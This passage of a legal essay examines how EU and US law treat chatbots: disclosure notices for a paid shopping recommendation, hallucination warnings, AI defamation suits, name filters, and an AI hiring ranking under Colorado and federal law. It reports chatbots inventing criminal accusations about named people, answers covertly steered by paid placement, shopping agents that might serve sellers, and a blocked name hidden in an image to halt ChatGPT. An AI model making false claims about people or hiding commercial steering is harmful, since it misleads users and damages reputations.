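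This is a good reason to let chatbots answer, but a weaker reason to make users bear all the losses from bad answers. A company with millions of users can absorb the occasional £20,000 mistake far more easily than Helen can. Its chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices. The case for leaving chatbots alone weakens as their makers start to earn money from what they recommend. Mills found no sign that technology firms wanted finance as a core business, but he warned about referral deals and paid placement.

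Britain's Designated Activities Regime could soften the all-or-nothing threshold, because it lets the Treasury have the FCA regulate a particular activity without requiring full authorisation. The rules could, for example, leave chatbots free to discuss pensions while banning undisclosed commission and requiring a proper complaints process. Mills suggests preparing tools of this kind and, in the longer term, asking the government for more direct powers, which would take legislation. In October the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

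## A shopping answer that must carry several notices

Mills worried that chatbot companies might start to earn money from what they recommend in financial answers. For ordinary shopping, EU law allows paid recommendations if the company discloses them, and that disclosure is one of several notices a single answer may need.

Paolo, who lives in Milan, asks a chatbot for a quiet vacuum cleaner under €200. The chatbot has kept a note from an earlier conversation that he has a dog. It suggests three models that work well on pet hair, writes a few sentences about each, and puts one first because its maker paid for that position. The table lists what the companies involved may have to tell him.

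| Notice | Legal source | Who owes it | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is dealing with an AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbot's provider | By the first interaction | Plain words that he can see or hear |
| The text is artificial | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Chatbot's provider | Whenever the chatbot writes text | Machine-readable mark, plus a way to detect it |
| The first model is an advertisement | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Chatbot company and vacuum maker | With the recommendation | Clear label, no set wording |
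| Who paid, and why he sees the ad | Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms | With each ad | Label, with the targeting criteria easy to reach from it |
| What decides the ranking | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Services that search different traders' offers | With the results | Section easy to reach from the results |
| How the company uses his data | GDPR, Article 13 | Controller | When it collects the data | Concise, in layers if it likes |
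| He can object to marketing use | GDPR, Article 21 | Controller | By the first communication | Explicit and separate from other information |
| How to contact the seller | Consumer Rights Directive | Seller | Before he buys | Postal address, telephone number and email |
| Answers may be wrong | Consumer law on misleading omissions | Chatbot company | In Italy, permanently for some companies | Line under the chat window |

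None of these duties conflicts with another, and the companies could avoid some of them by dropping the advertisement or ignoring Paolo's history.

### Advertising, data and contact details

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading sales methods, contains a blacklist of practices that are always unlawful. Two entries come close to covering Paolo's answer. A trader may not pay for promotion in editorial content without making the payment clear, and a company may not sell a higher place in search results without disclosing it. Legislators had magazines and search engines in mind, so a court might have to decide whether a chat reply counts as editorial content or search results. If it counted as neither, the Directive's general rule against hiding a commercial purpose would still apply, but a regulator would have to show that the omission was likely to affect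 a consumer's decision.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires more detail, including the advertiser's name and the main reasons this user sees the ad. But it applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A chatbot that answers Paolo privately is probably not one, while an assistant inside a marketplace or a social network is more likely to be covered. Paolo may learn less about an ad in a chatbot's own app than about the same ad on a marketplace.

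The GDPR applies because of the note about his dog. The company must explain what it uses his data for, on what legal ground and for how long. Data protection authorities accept a short first notice with links to the rest, but a company that uses his history for direct marketing cannot put his right to object only behind a link. If the seller also used his history to set the price, the Consumer Rights Directive would require it to tell him.

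A shop cannot make a chatbot its only contact channel, according to the *Digital Fairness Act Series* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. However, consumers have no general right to insist on a human. Paolo can demand an email address, but he cannot demand that a person handle his complaint about the vacuum cleaner.

### What counts as enough under Article 50

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent AI notice before the first exchange is usually enough. It is not enough to put a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or announce that "Services on this website use AI". Companies should add reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, AI companions and agents that act for the user, but the guidelines do not list ordinary shopping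 among these.

The European Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly and would not let a company rely on it when the general public, including children and people with cognitive disabilities, can use the chatbot. The company behind Paolo's chatbot must therefore tell him that he is talking to an AI, even though he almost certainly knows this. If the chatbot wrote to a shop to ask for a discount, it would also have to tell the shop's staff that it was an AI acting for Paolo.

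Whether the answer needs a machine-readable mark depends on what the chatbot produces. A newly written summary of reviews needs one, but a list that only ranks existing products doesn't, and neither do very short outputs such as captions. The provider must also make sure that people can check for the mark and get a readable result, but Paolo will learn nothing from the mark unless he checks.

Short text is hard to mark. A mark in a file's metadata usually disappears when someone copies the words into an email. A watermark in the text, which nudges the model towards certain words in a pattern that software can recognise, survives copying better but is hard to detect in a few sentences. The guidelines require only what is technically feasible and allow a single technique if it is good enough. The voluntary code of practice on marking, which the Commission published in June, generally calls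 for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The firm puts the maximum fine for failing to mark at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Older systems, which had extra time, have had to comply since 2 December.

### The DeepSeek case

No EU law mentions hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. But Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, has gotten three companies to issue warnings about them.

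The AGCM opened its first case in June 2025, against the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's existing notice told users that they were using an AI and that the replies were "for reference only", according to Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The AGCM considered this insufficient. In December 2025 it closed the case in return for binding commitments, including a permanent banner in Italian below the input box that advises users to check the answers. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek had 90 days to comply.

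The French company Mistral and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots, made similar commitments. According to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), users must also see a warning before they register or pay. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

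The AGCM closed all three cases without finding an infringement, so they show what one authority expects but do not establish that a chatbot without such a banner breaks the law. Like the health disclaimers, a banner probably would not excuse a specific false claim, such as a paid recommendation that understates the vacuum cleaner's noise.

### The same answer in the United States

An American user would probably get fewer notices. An endorser must clearly disclose a payment that the audience would not expect, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Endorsement Guides, which explain how Section 5 applies to recommendations. The 2023 revision covers endorsers that only appear to be people, which might include chatbots. FTC staff wrote the same year that people should know when a commercial relationship steers an AI's answer. A visible ad label would probably satisfy the FTC, which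 generally accepts that clear disclosure can cure deception.

State laws on chatbot disclosure mostly apply when someone might be fooled. California's 2019 bot law prohibits hiding a bot's identity to deceive someone into buying something. Maine requires a notice when a reasonable consumer could mistake a business's chatbot for a human, and Utah generally requires an answer when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. Under laws like California's and Maine's, an openly artificial chatbot may need no AI notice. California's law on marking AI-generated content covers images, video and audio, but not text. New York is stricter than the EU in requiring a shop that uses personal data to set a price by algorithm to display a sentence whose wording the statute dictates.

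### Whether people notice

Most of the notices the companies must give Paolo will sit behind links that very few people open. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required handing over a first-born child as payment.

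Layering makes a notice quicker to read, but not necessarily easier to understand. In 2009, Aleecia McDonald and colleagues had 749 internet users answer questions about privacy policies, comparing ordinary policies with layered ones that had a short summary on top. People answered faster with the layered versions but less accurately, and they did not reliably understand any of the formats. A summary saves time partly because readers stop there, so most of them never see what the company leaves for the second layer.

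Ad labels have a better chance, but much depends on their position. In a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, fewer than 8% of 242 participants recognised an article on a news page as paid advertising. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment, 90% noticed a label in the middle of the article, compared with 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top. For Paolo, that favours a label beside the vacuum cleaner's name over a general statement that answers may contain advertising.

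In 2024, Brian Tang and colleagues ran the study closest to his situation. They gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled personalised ads or labelled personalised ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. So the label tells users about ads they might otherwise miss, and a company that earns money from ads has a reason to make the label hard to notice.

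The AI notice can have a large effect when people don't expect a machine. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as well as skilled staff, but disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%. But Paolo opened a chatbot app on purpose, so the notice that Article 50(1) guarantees him is probably the one he needs least.

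None of these experiments tested nine notices together, but they suggest that people act on a short, surprising fact they come across while deciding and ignore most of the rest.

### Duplicated or complementary

Technology companies see much of this as repetition. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, told the European Commission that a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, would "merely duplicate existing regulations". The complaint is strongest for start-ups, because a company with five employees has to check almost as many laws as one with five thousand. The Commission allows a small provider to take its resources into account when deciding how elaborate its AI notice should be, but a company's size does not affect whether a mark is technically feasible.

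The argument for keeping each notice is that each gives Paolo different information. Without the ad label, he would think the chatbot had honestly judged the first machine to be the best. Without the notice about how the company uses his data, he would not know that his dog had influenced the answer. He needs the contact details if the machine breaks, and the warning about errors might prompt him to check the noise level before he pays. Regulators use the same reasoning. According to the guidelines, consumer law may require a company to disclose before a sale that its service runs on AI, even where Article 50 does not require a notice because the AI is obvious.

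Paolo sees less duplication on his screen than the table suggests. One line under the chat window can state that he is talking to an AI that makes mistakes. A label beside the first vacuum cleaner can name the maker as the advertiser and link to an explanation of the ranking and targeting. The data notice needs its own space, the seller's contact details belong at the checkout, and the mark is invisible. The companies have a stronger complaint about the legal work behind those few lines, which better design can't remove.

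Consumer advocates also want more than extra notices. According to a 2021 study for BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, digital markets make almost everyone vulnerable, however well informed they are. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the digital rights group EDRi in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly criticises the new consumer proposal for still leaving too much work to users. If notices are as weak as the experiments suggest, that criticism is stronger than the case for any particular label.

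### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing blacklist. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

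For a chatbot outside the Digital Services Act, the most important change may be a ban on targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as health data. The ban would apply to traders whether or not they run a platform. Where the proposal and the Act overlap, the Act would take precedence. Christoph Busch, a law professor who contributed to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), thinks the proposal fits existing law well and fills gaps, including one on AI shopping agents.

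Under the rules Dolejš describes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Paolo would have to choose, when he first used a shopping agent, whether to approve every purchase, only certain kinds, or none. A separate duty to inform consumers is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents", presumably by serving sellers while they shop for the user. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one rule in the package could become the new cookie banner. People could click through the choice of approval level in the same way, but it would at least decide whether the agent can spend Paolo's money without asking. If he chose to approve purchases, the agent would have to show him the price and the seller's name before he agreed.

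## A false statement about a named person

In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a father who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and gone to prison for 21 years. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. The answer gave the right number of sons and home town, which would have made the rest easier to believe.

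Data protection law and defamation law both apply to an answer like this. Data protection law covers whether the information a company handles about a person is correct, and defamation law covers how a statement affects what other people think of him. As with the fake nude, a company could satisfy both by having the chatbot refuse, because neither law requires it to discuss anyone. If the chatbot does answer and gives false information about the person, the two laws differ in what he has to prove and what remedies he can get.

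### The accuracy principle

A false claim that a named person committed murder is personal data under the GDPR, because information about an identifiable person need not be true to count. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to have data erased in some cases, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond to a request under either article.

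The Vienna-based privacy group noyb took up Holmen's case. Its *Complaint* (2025), sent to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy principle. The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further) until it stops producing inaccurate results.

OpenAI has a possible defence in the wording of Article 5, which judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing. The company could argue that ChatGPT is meant to write probable text, not to serve as a criminal register, and that it warns users of mistakes. A lawyer for noyb has said that a "tiny disclaimer" is not enough, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. A task force of European data protection authorities, whose views do not bind courts, took a similar position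 in 2024. It thought users would probably take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact, and concluded that warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

### Correcting a record that does not exist

A language model has no entry for a person that someone could find and correct, as a bank clerk can correct a customer's birth date. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word of a text, and it then writes its answers word by word. For a famous person, the training text usually contains enough for the model to get the main facts right. For someone who hardly appears in that text, the model still produces the sort of words that tend to follow such a question. It probably composed the story about Holmen only when he asked.

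This makes the usual remedies a poor fit. Erasing Holmen from the training data would not remove the story, which was never there, and would leave the model with even less information about him. In a settlement published by the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026), a company checked its training data for a person's email address, found no match and promised to filter that person's data out of future training. This helps people who don't want a company to train on their posts, but it would do little for Holmen.

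Fine-tuning can suppress one false answer, but a differently worded question may bring it back. Web search works better because the chatbot can read about a person before answering. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer gives the murder story, and noyb attributes this change to web search. The group still worries that the false information may be in the model.

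Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store it, so people's rights cover a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, and that authorities have to judge this case by case. On either view, the answer about Holmen is personal data. But if Hamburg is right, he can demand a better answer but not a change to the model.

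An earlier noyb complaint against OpenAI, filed in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, heise online reports. Austria's authority passed that complaint to the Irish regulator, which was still handling it in March 2025. The Irish regulator now leads the Holmen case too, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

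### What an American plaintiff must prove

An American in Holmen's position would probably think first of a defamation suit. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware court opinion, lists five elements of the claim:

- The statement is defamatory.
- The defendant published it to a third party.
- It refers to the plaintiff.
- The third party understands its defamatory character.
- It caused injury.

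The plaintiff must also prove fault, and the degree required depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite.

Holmen would first have trouble proving publication, because he asked the question himself. He would have no defamation claim unless somebody else had received the same answer. The GDPR doesn't require publication, since data can be inaccurate even if nobody else reads it. This is a considerable advantage with chatbots, because they answer one person at a time and the victim has no way to find out who else asked.

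### The warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. According to the summary, Walters was the organisation's finance chief and had been accused of embezzling its money. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, reports that he had never held that post and that the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

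The court first held that the summary did not defame Walters. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The judge considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period in question, according to AEI, a think tank. Within about 90 minutes, he knew the accusation was false.

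Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. The judge answered that this argument would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake regardless of how careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

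It is uncertain how much warnings will count in other cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such suits. Goldman, a law professor, also thought the case too weak to teach much. His second point seems the better guide, because Riehl received unusually specific warnings about the document he had asked about, whereas a standing line under the chat window gives a reader no particular reason to doubt one accusation. AEI adds that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws, which is a good incentive, although warning users about a flaw costs companies less than fixing it.

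### Two suits against Google

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine such claims filed by American plaintiffs by June 2026. The one closest to Holmen's experience concerns James Keene, who as a prisoner helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. In 2025, people who searched Google for Keene's net worth allegedly saw AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, stating that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries cited Wikipedia, but the page contained no such statement.

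Google relied on *Walters*, but in September 2026 a federal judge, Thomas Durkin, found the comparison unpersuasive and let most of the claim go ahead, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Durkin reasoned that Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to write something for him, while somebody who types a name into Google wants facts. He also found that a link to a correct source was not enough to correct the summary, because many readers would see no reason to open it. He left the effect of any warning from Google for later, because the two sides disagree about whether one appeared.

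Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. That is normally very hard when a machine invents a sentence that nobody at the company has read, but it becomes easier once the person has complained. Keene says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised, and his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that false summaries continued into late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google had not responded at the time of that report.

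The conservative activist Robby Starbuck makes a similar argument in the Delaware case. He wrote to Google's lawyers in July and August 2025, and his suit lists 22 later statements, including claims that he had shot a man and been accused of raping a minor. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit, so it can move to the exchange of evidence. Unlike the Georgia court, Adams did not require Starbuck to show that any reader believed the statements.

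Starbuck also relies on Google's AI telling him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. Adams called this theory "sensational" but accepted it at this early stage, when a claim need only be possible. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses it as a way to prove actual malice. The letters to Google look like much better evidence than the AI's statements, because a system that makes up criminal convictions can just as easily make up a confession. Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias and hallucinations.

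### Section 230 and AI text

American platforms usually defend against defamation claims by citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a neighbour writes on Facebook that Holmen is a murderer, Holmen can sue the neighbour but not Facebook. The immunity does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the debate over whether it covers AI text is mostly about those words.

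Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who wrote the law, have said the same. An AI company can argue that its model assembles sentences from what other people have written, at a user's request, and that courts have protected automated tools before. In 2016 a federal appeals court held Google immune when a search snippet, clipped automatically from a legal website, seemed to connect Colin O'Kroley with a child sex offence. But the words in that snippet came from the website, whereas no person had written that Holmen killed his sons.

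Google did not rely on the immunity in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, though it may do so later. In *Bouck*, an online advertising case, a court let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling binds no other court. The immunity is probably strongest where an AI summary accurately repeats a false statement from someone else's website. The two newest suits in The Volokh Conspiracy's count fall between repeating a false statement and creating one, because they accuse AI systems of overstating allegations in real documents.

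### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone furthest in treating AI text as the company's own statement. People who searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that confirmed the suspicion and described subscription traps. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*.

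On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about the publishers in its AI overview. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and held Google directly responsible for it (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). It also rejected Google's argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). The order is a temporary injunction, and Google was already challenging it by mid-June (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). The publishers could not have used the GDPR, because it protects people and not companies. However, the court's reasoning that the overview is Google's own content would apply equally to false claims about a person.

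### Damages, correction or silence

| Regime | Fault | Burden of proof | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None for correction; presumed for compensation | The person shows that the data is wrong; the company shows that it took reasonable steps | Correction or erasure |
| US defamation law, private person | Usually negligence | The plaintiff proves fault and, on matters of public concern, falsity | Damages |
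| US defamation law, public figure | Actual malice | The plaintiff, by clear and convincing evidence | Damages |
| German civil law | None for an injunction | The speaker must normally prove that a damaging claim of fact is true | Order not to repeat the statement, backed by fines |

The best remedy depends on the harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The company says the defamation cost it $24.7 million in 2024, so it has good reason to want damages. 報新聞 reports that in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court without deciding whether the overview was defamatory.

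According to heise online, Holmen mainly feared that somebody could read the answer and believe it. Damages would not change the answer that the next person reads. American courts are also reluctant to forbid a defendant to repeat a statement, because the Constitution protects free speech. Correction would suit Holmen best, but OpenAI has described it as technically impossible.

Blocking a person's name is technically much simpler than correcting what a model says about them. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found that other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. He threatened to sue in 2023 but never did. ChatGPT had also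 accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it restored that name within days.

A filter of this kind is a crude form of strictest-rule compliance. It satisfies every regime in the table, because a chatbot that cannot write a person's name cannot defame them or give inaccurate data about them. The filter matched only the letters of the name, so it also affected every other David Mayer and Brian Hood. The technology site Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of either name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A researcher also showed that a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image could halt a conversation, so anyone could have used the names to stop ChatGPT from reading a web page.

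The filter also removed true information. Turley writes and testifies about public affairs, and users could no longer ask ChatGPT what he had argued. Such a filter could hide a real bribery conviction, which the convicted person might welcome. A narrower filter could block only the false claim, but the company would then have to keep a list of named people and the crimes falsely attributed to them, which would itself be personal data.

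## A ranking of job applicants under Colorado and federal law

In the examples so far, a company could obey every rule at once. The Trump administration argues that state laws against biased AI may make this impossible by pushing a company into deceiving its customers, which Section 5 forbids.

Suppose 200 people apply for sales jobs at a Denver firm, 100 from ethnic group A and 100 from ethnic group B. The firm uses an AI tool that ranks the applicants and recommends 50 people from group A for interview, but only 30 from group B. The tool's vendor would like it to recommend 40 from group B. Whether the vendor may make that change, and whom it must tell, depends on federal civil rights law, on a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on how the FTC reads Section 5 of the FTC Act.

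### Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* by Kevin Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who used to advise an FTC chair. The order relies mainly on federal agencies. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the FTC to explain when Section 5 displaces state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Its main target was Colorado's 2024 AI law.

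The FTC missed its 90-day deadline by almost four months and published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote (FTC (2026)). Its argument has four steps:

- AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answer they can.
- Users therefore expect a system to pursue the goal they set for it.
- A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal is likely to mislead them, which breaches Section 5.
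- This remains true if the company does it to obey a state law.

A company may avoid deception by being open about its model's aims, according to the FTC's summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Hallucinations alone do not breach Section 5, because they result from technical limitations rather than a decision to steer, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Companies may also balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity.

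The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still a proposal. Comments closed on 31 July, the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and there is no sign that the FTC has finalised it since. Even a final version would only announce how the agency intends to use its powers, and courts could disagree with it.

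### Colorado's two laws

The 2024 act would have been the first in the United States to put broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026)), and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. A pending lawsuit by xAI may delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

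| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful effects on a group | No duty of its own; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Before the decision | Notice to the applicant | Notice to the applicant; a prominent public notice is enough |
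| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of wrong data, appeal to a human | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must allow 60 days to fix a fixable breach until 2030 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan or other listed opportunity. It expressly mentions rankings. The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the Denver firm, and explain how to monitor the tool.

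If the firm rejects everyone whom the tool did not recommend, it must send 120 explanations within 30 days. Each must describe in plain language what part the tool played and how to ask for more detail. An applicant can then have a wrong employment date corrected, but has no right to a different score. Whoever reviews a rejection must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the ranking. Each breach can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

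General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms prohibit that use. A recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot despite its terms probably loses the exemption, because the recruiter intends to use it for a hiring decision. The recruiter's firm would then have to provide the notices and explanations, while the chatbot's maker would have few or no obligations.

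None of these duties requires the vendor to change the ranking, so it could leave the figures at 50 and 30 and still comply with SB 26-189 in full. Yet the FTC thinks the new act is no better than the old one in the risks it would create for AI companies, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. The FTC's strongest basis for this is probably the provision that divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination lawsuits. The act also voids contract clauses that would make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such a tool. A vendor therefore has a reason to worry about a lopsided ranking. But these lawsuits arise under existing discrimination law, and the act creates no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

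### From 30 recommendations to 40

The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It also restricts practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage, which lawyers call disparate impact.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for disparate impact. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it was below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In the example, the rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. If the tool recommended 40 people from group B, the ratio would be 0.8, which just meets the guideline. Sample size also matters. If the tool favoured neither group, a gap of 50 to 30 would arise by chance about four times in a thousand, while a gap of 50 to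 40 would arise about 15% of the time.

A ratio of 0.6 doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can defend the ranking by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, an applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but the order did not change Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

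The vendor has several ways to reach 40. One is to look for factors that lower group B's scores without predicting who sells well. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted more men than women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, which had no bearing on their qualifications. Removing such a factor is retuning. The same formula still applies to every applicant, and the new ranking is probably better.

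The vendor could instead add a few points to every score in group B. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Courts have not settled whether an AI ranking is such a test, but the general ban on unequal treatment would probably apply even if it isn't.

Retuning becomes legally riskier if the vendor tries formulas until one produces the number 40. Every applicant then gets the same formula, but the vendor has chosen it for its racial result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. The Court also accepted that an employer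 may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. The vendor is therefore much safer retuning before anyone applies than after seeing the names of the 80 people it recommended.

| Vendor's choice | Title VII | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 26-189 | Section 5, as the FTC proposes to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ranking at 50 and 30 | Evidence of disparate impact; the employer may be able to justify it | Possible breach of the duty of care | Allows | Allows |
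| Drop a factor that does not predict sales | Allows | Fits the duty of care | Allows | Allows, since accuracy does not suffer |
| Retune at some cost in accuracy | Unsettled, and riskier with a numerical target | May fit the duty of care | Allows | Allows if the vendor discloses it |
| Add points for group B | Very probably forbids | Did not require | Does not require | Allows if the vendor discloses it |

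The second choice is lawful under all four, but it may not bring the figure all the way to 40, because some of the gap may come from factors that do predict sales.

The result also depends on how many interviews the firm can hold. If it interviews 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, it holds ten more interviews. If it has time for only 80, the smallest change that meets the guideline is to interview 44 from group A and 36 from group B, and six people from group A lose an interview they would otherwise have had.

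### Express, impossibility and obstacle pre-emption

Courts distinguish several forms of pre-emption, and three matter here.

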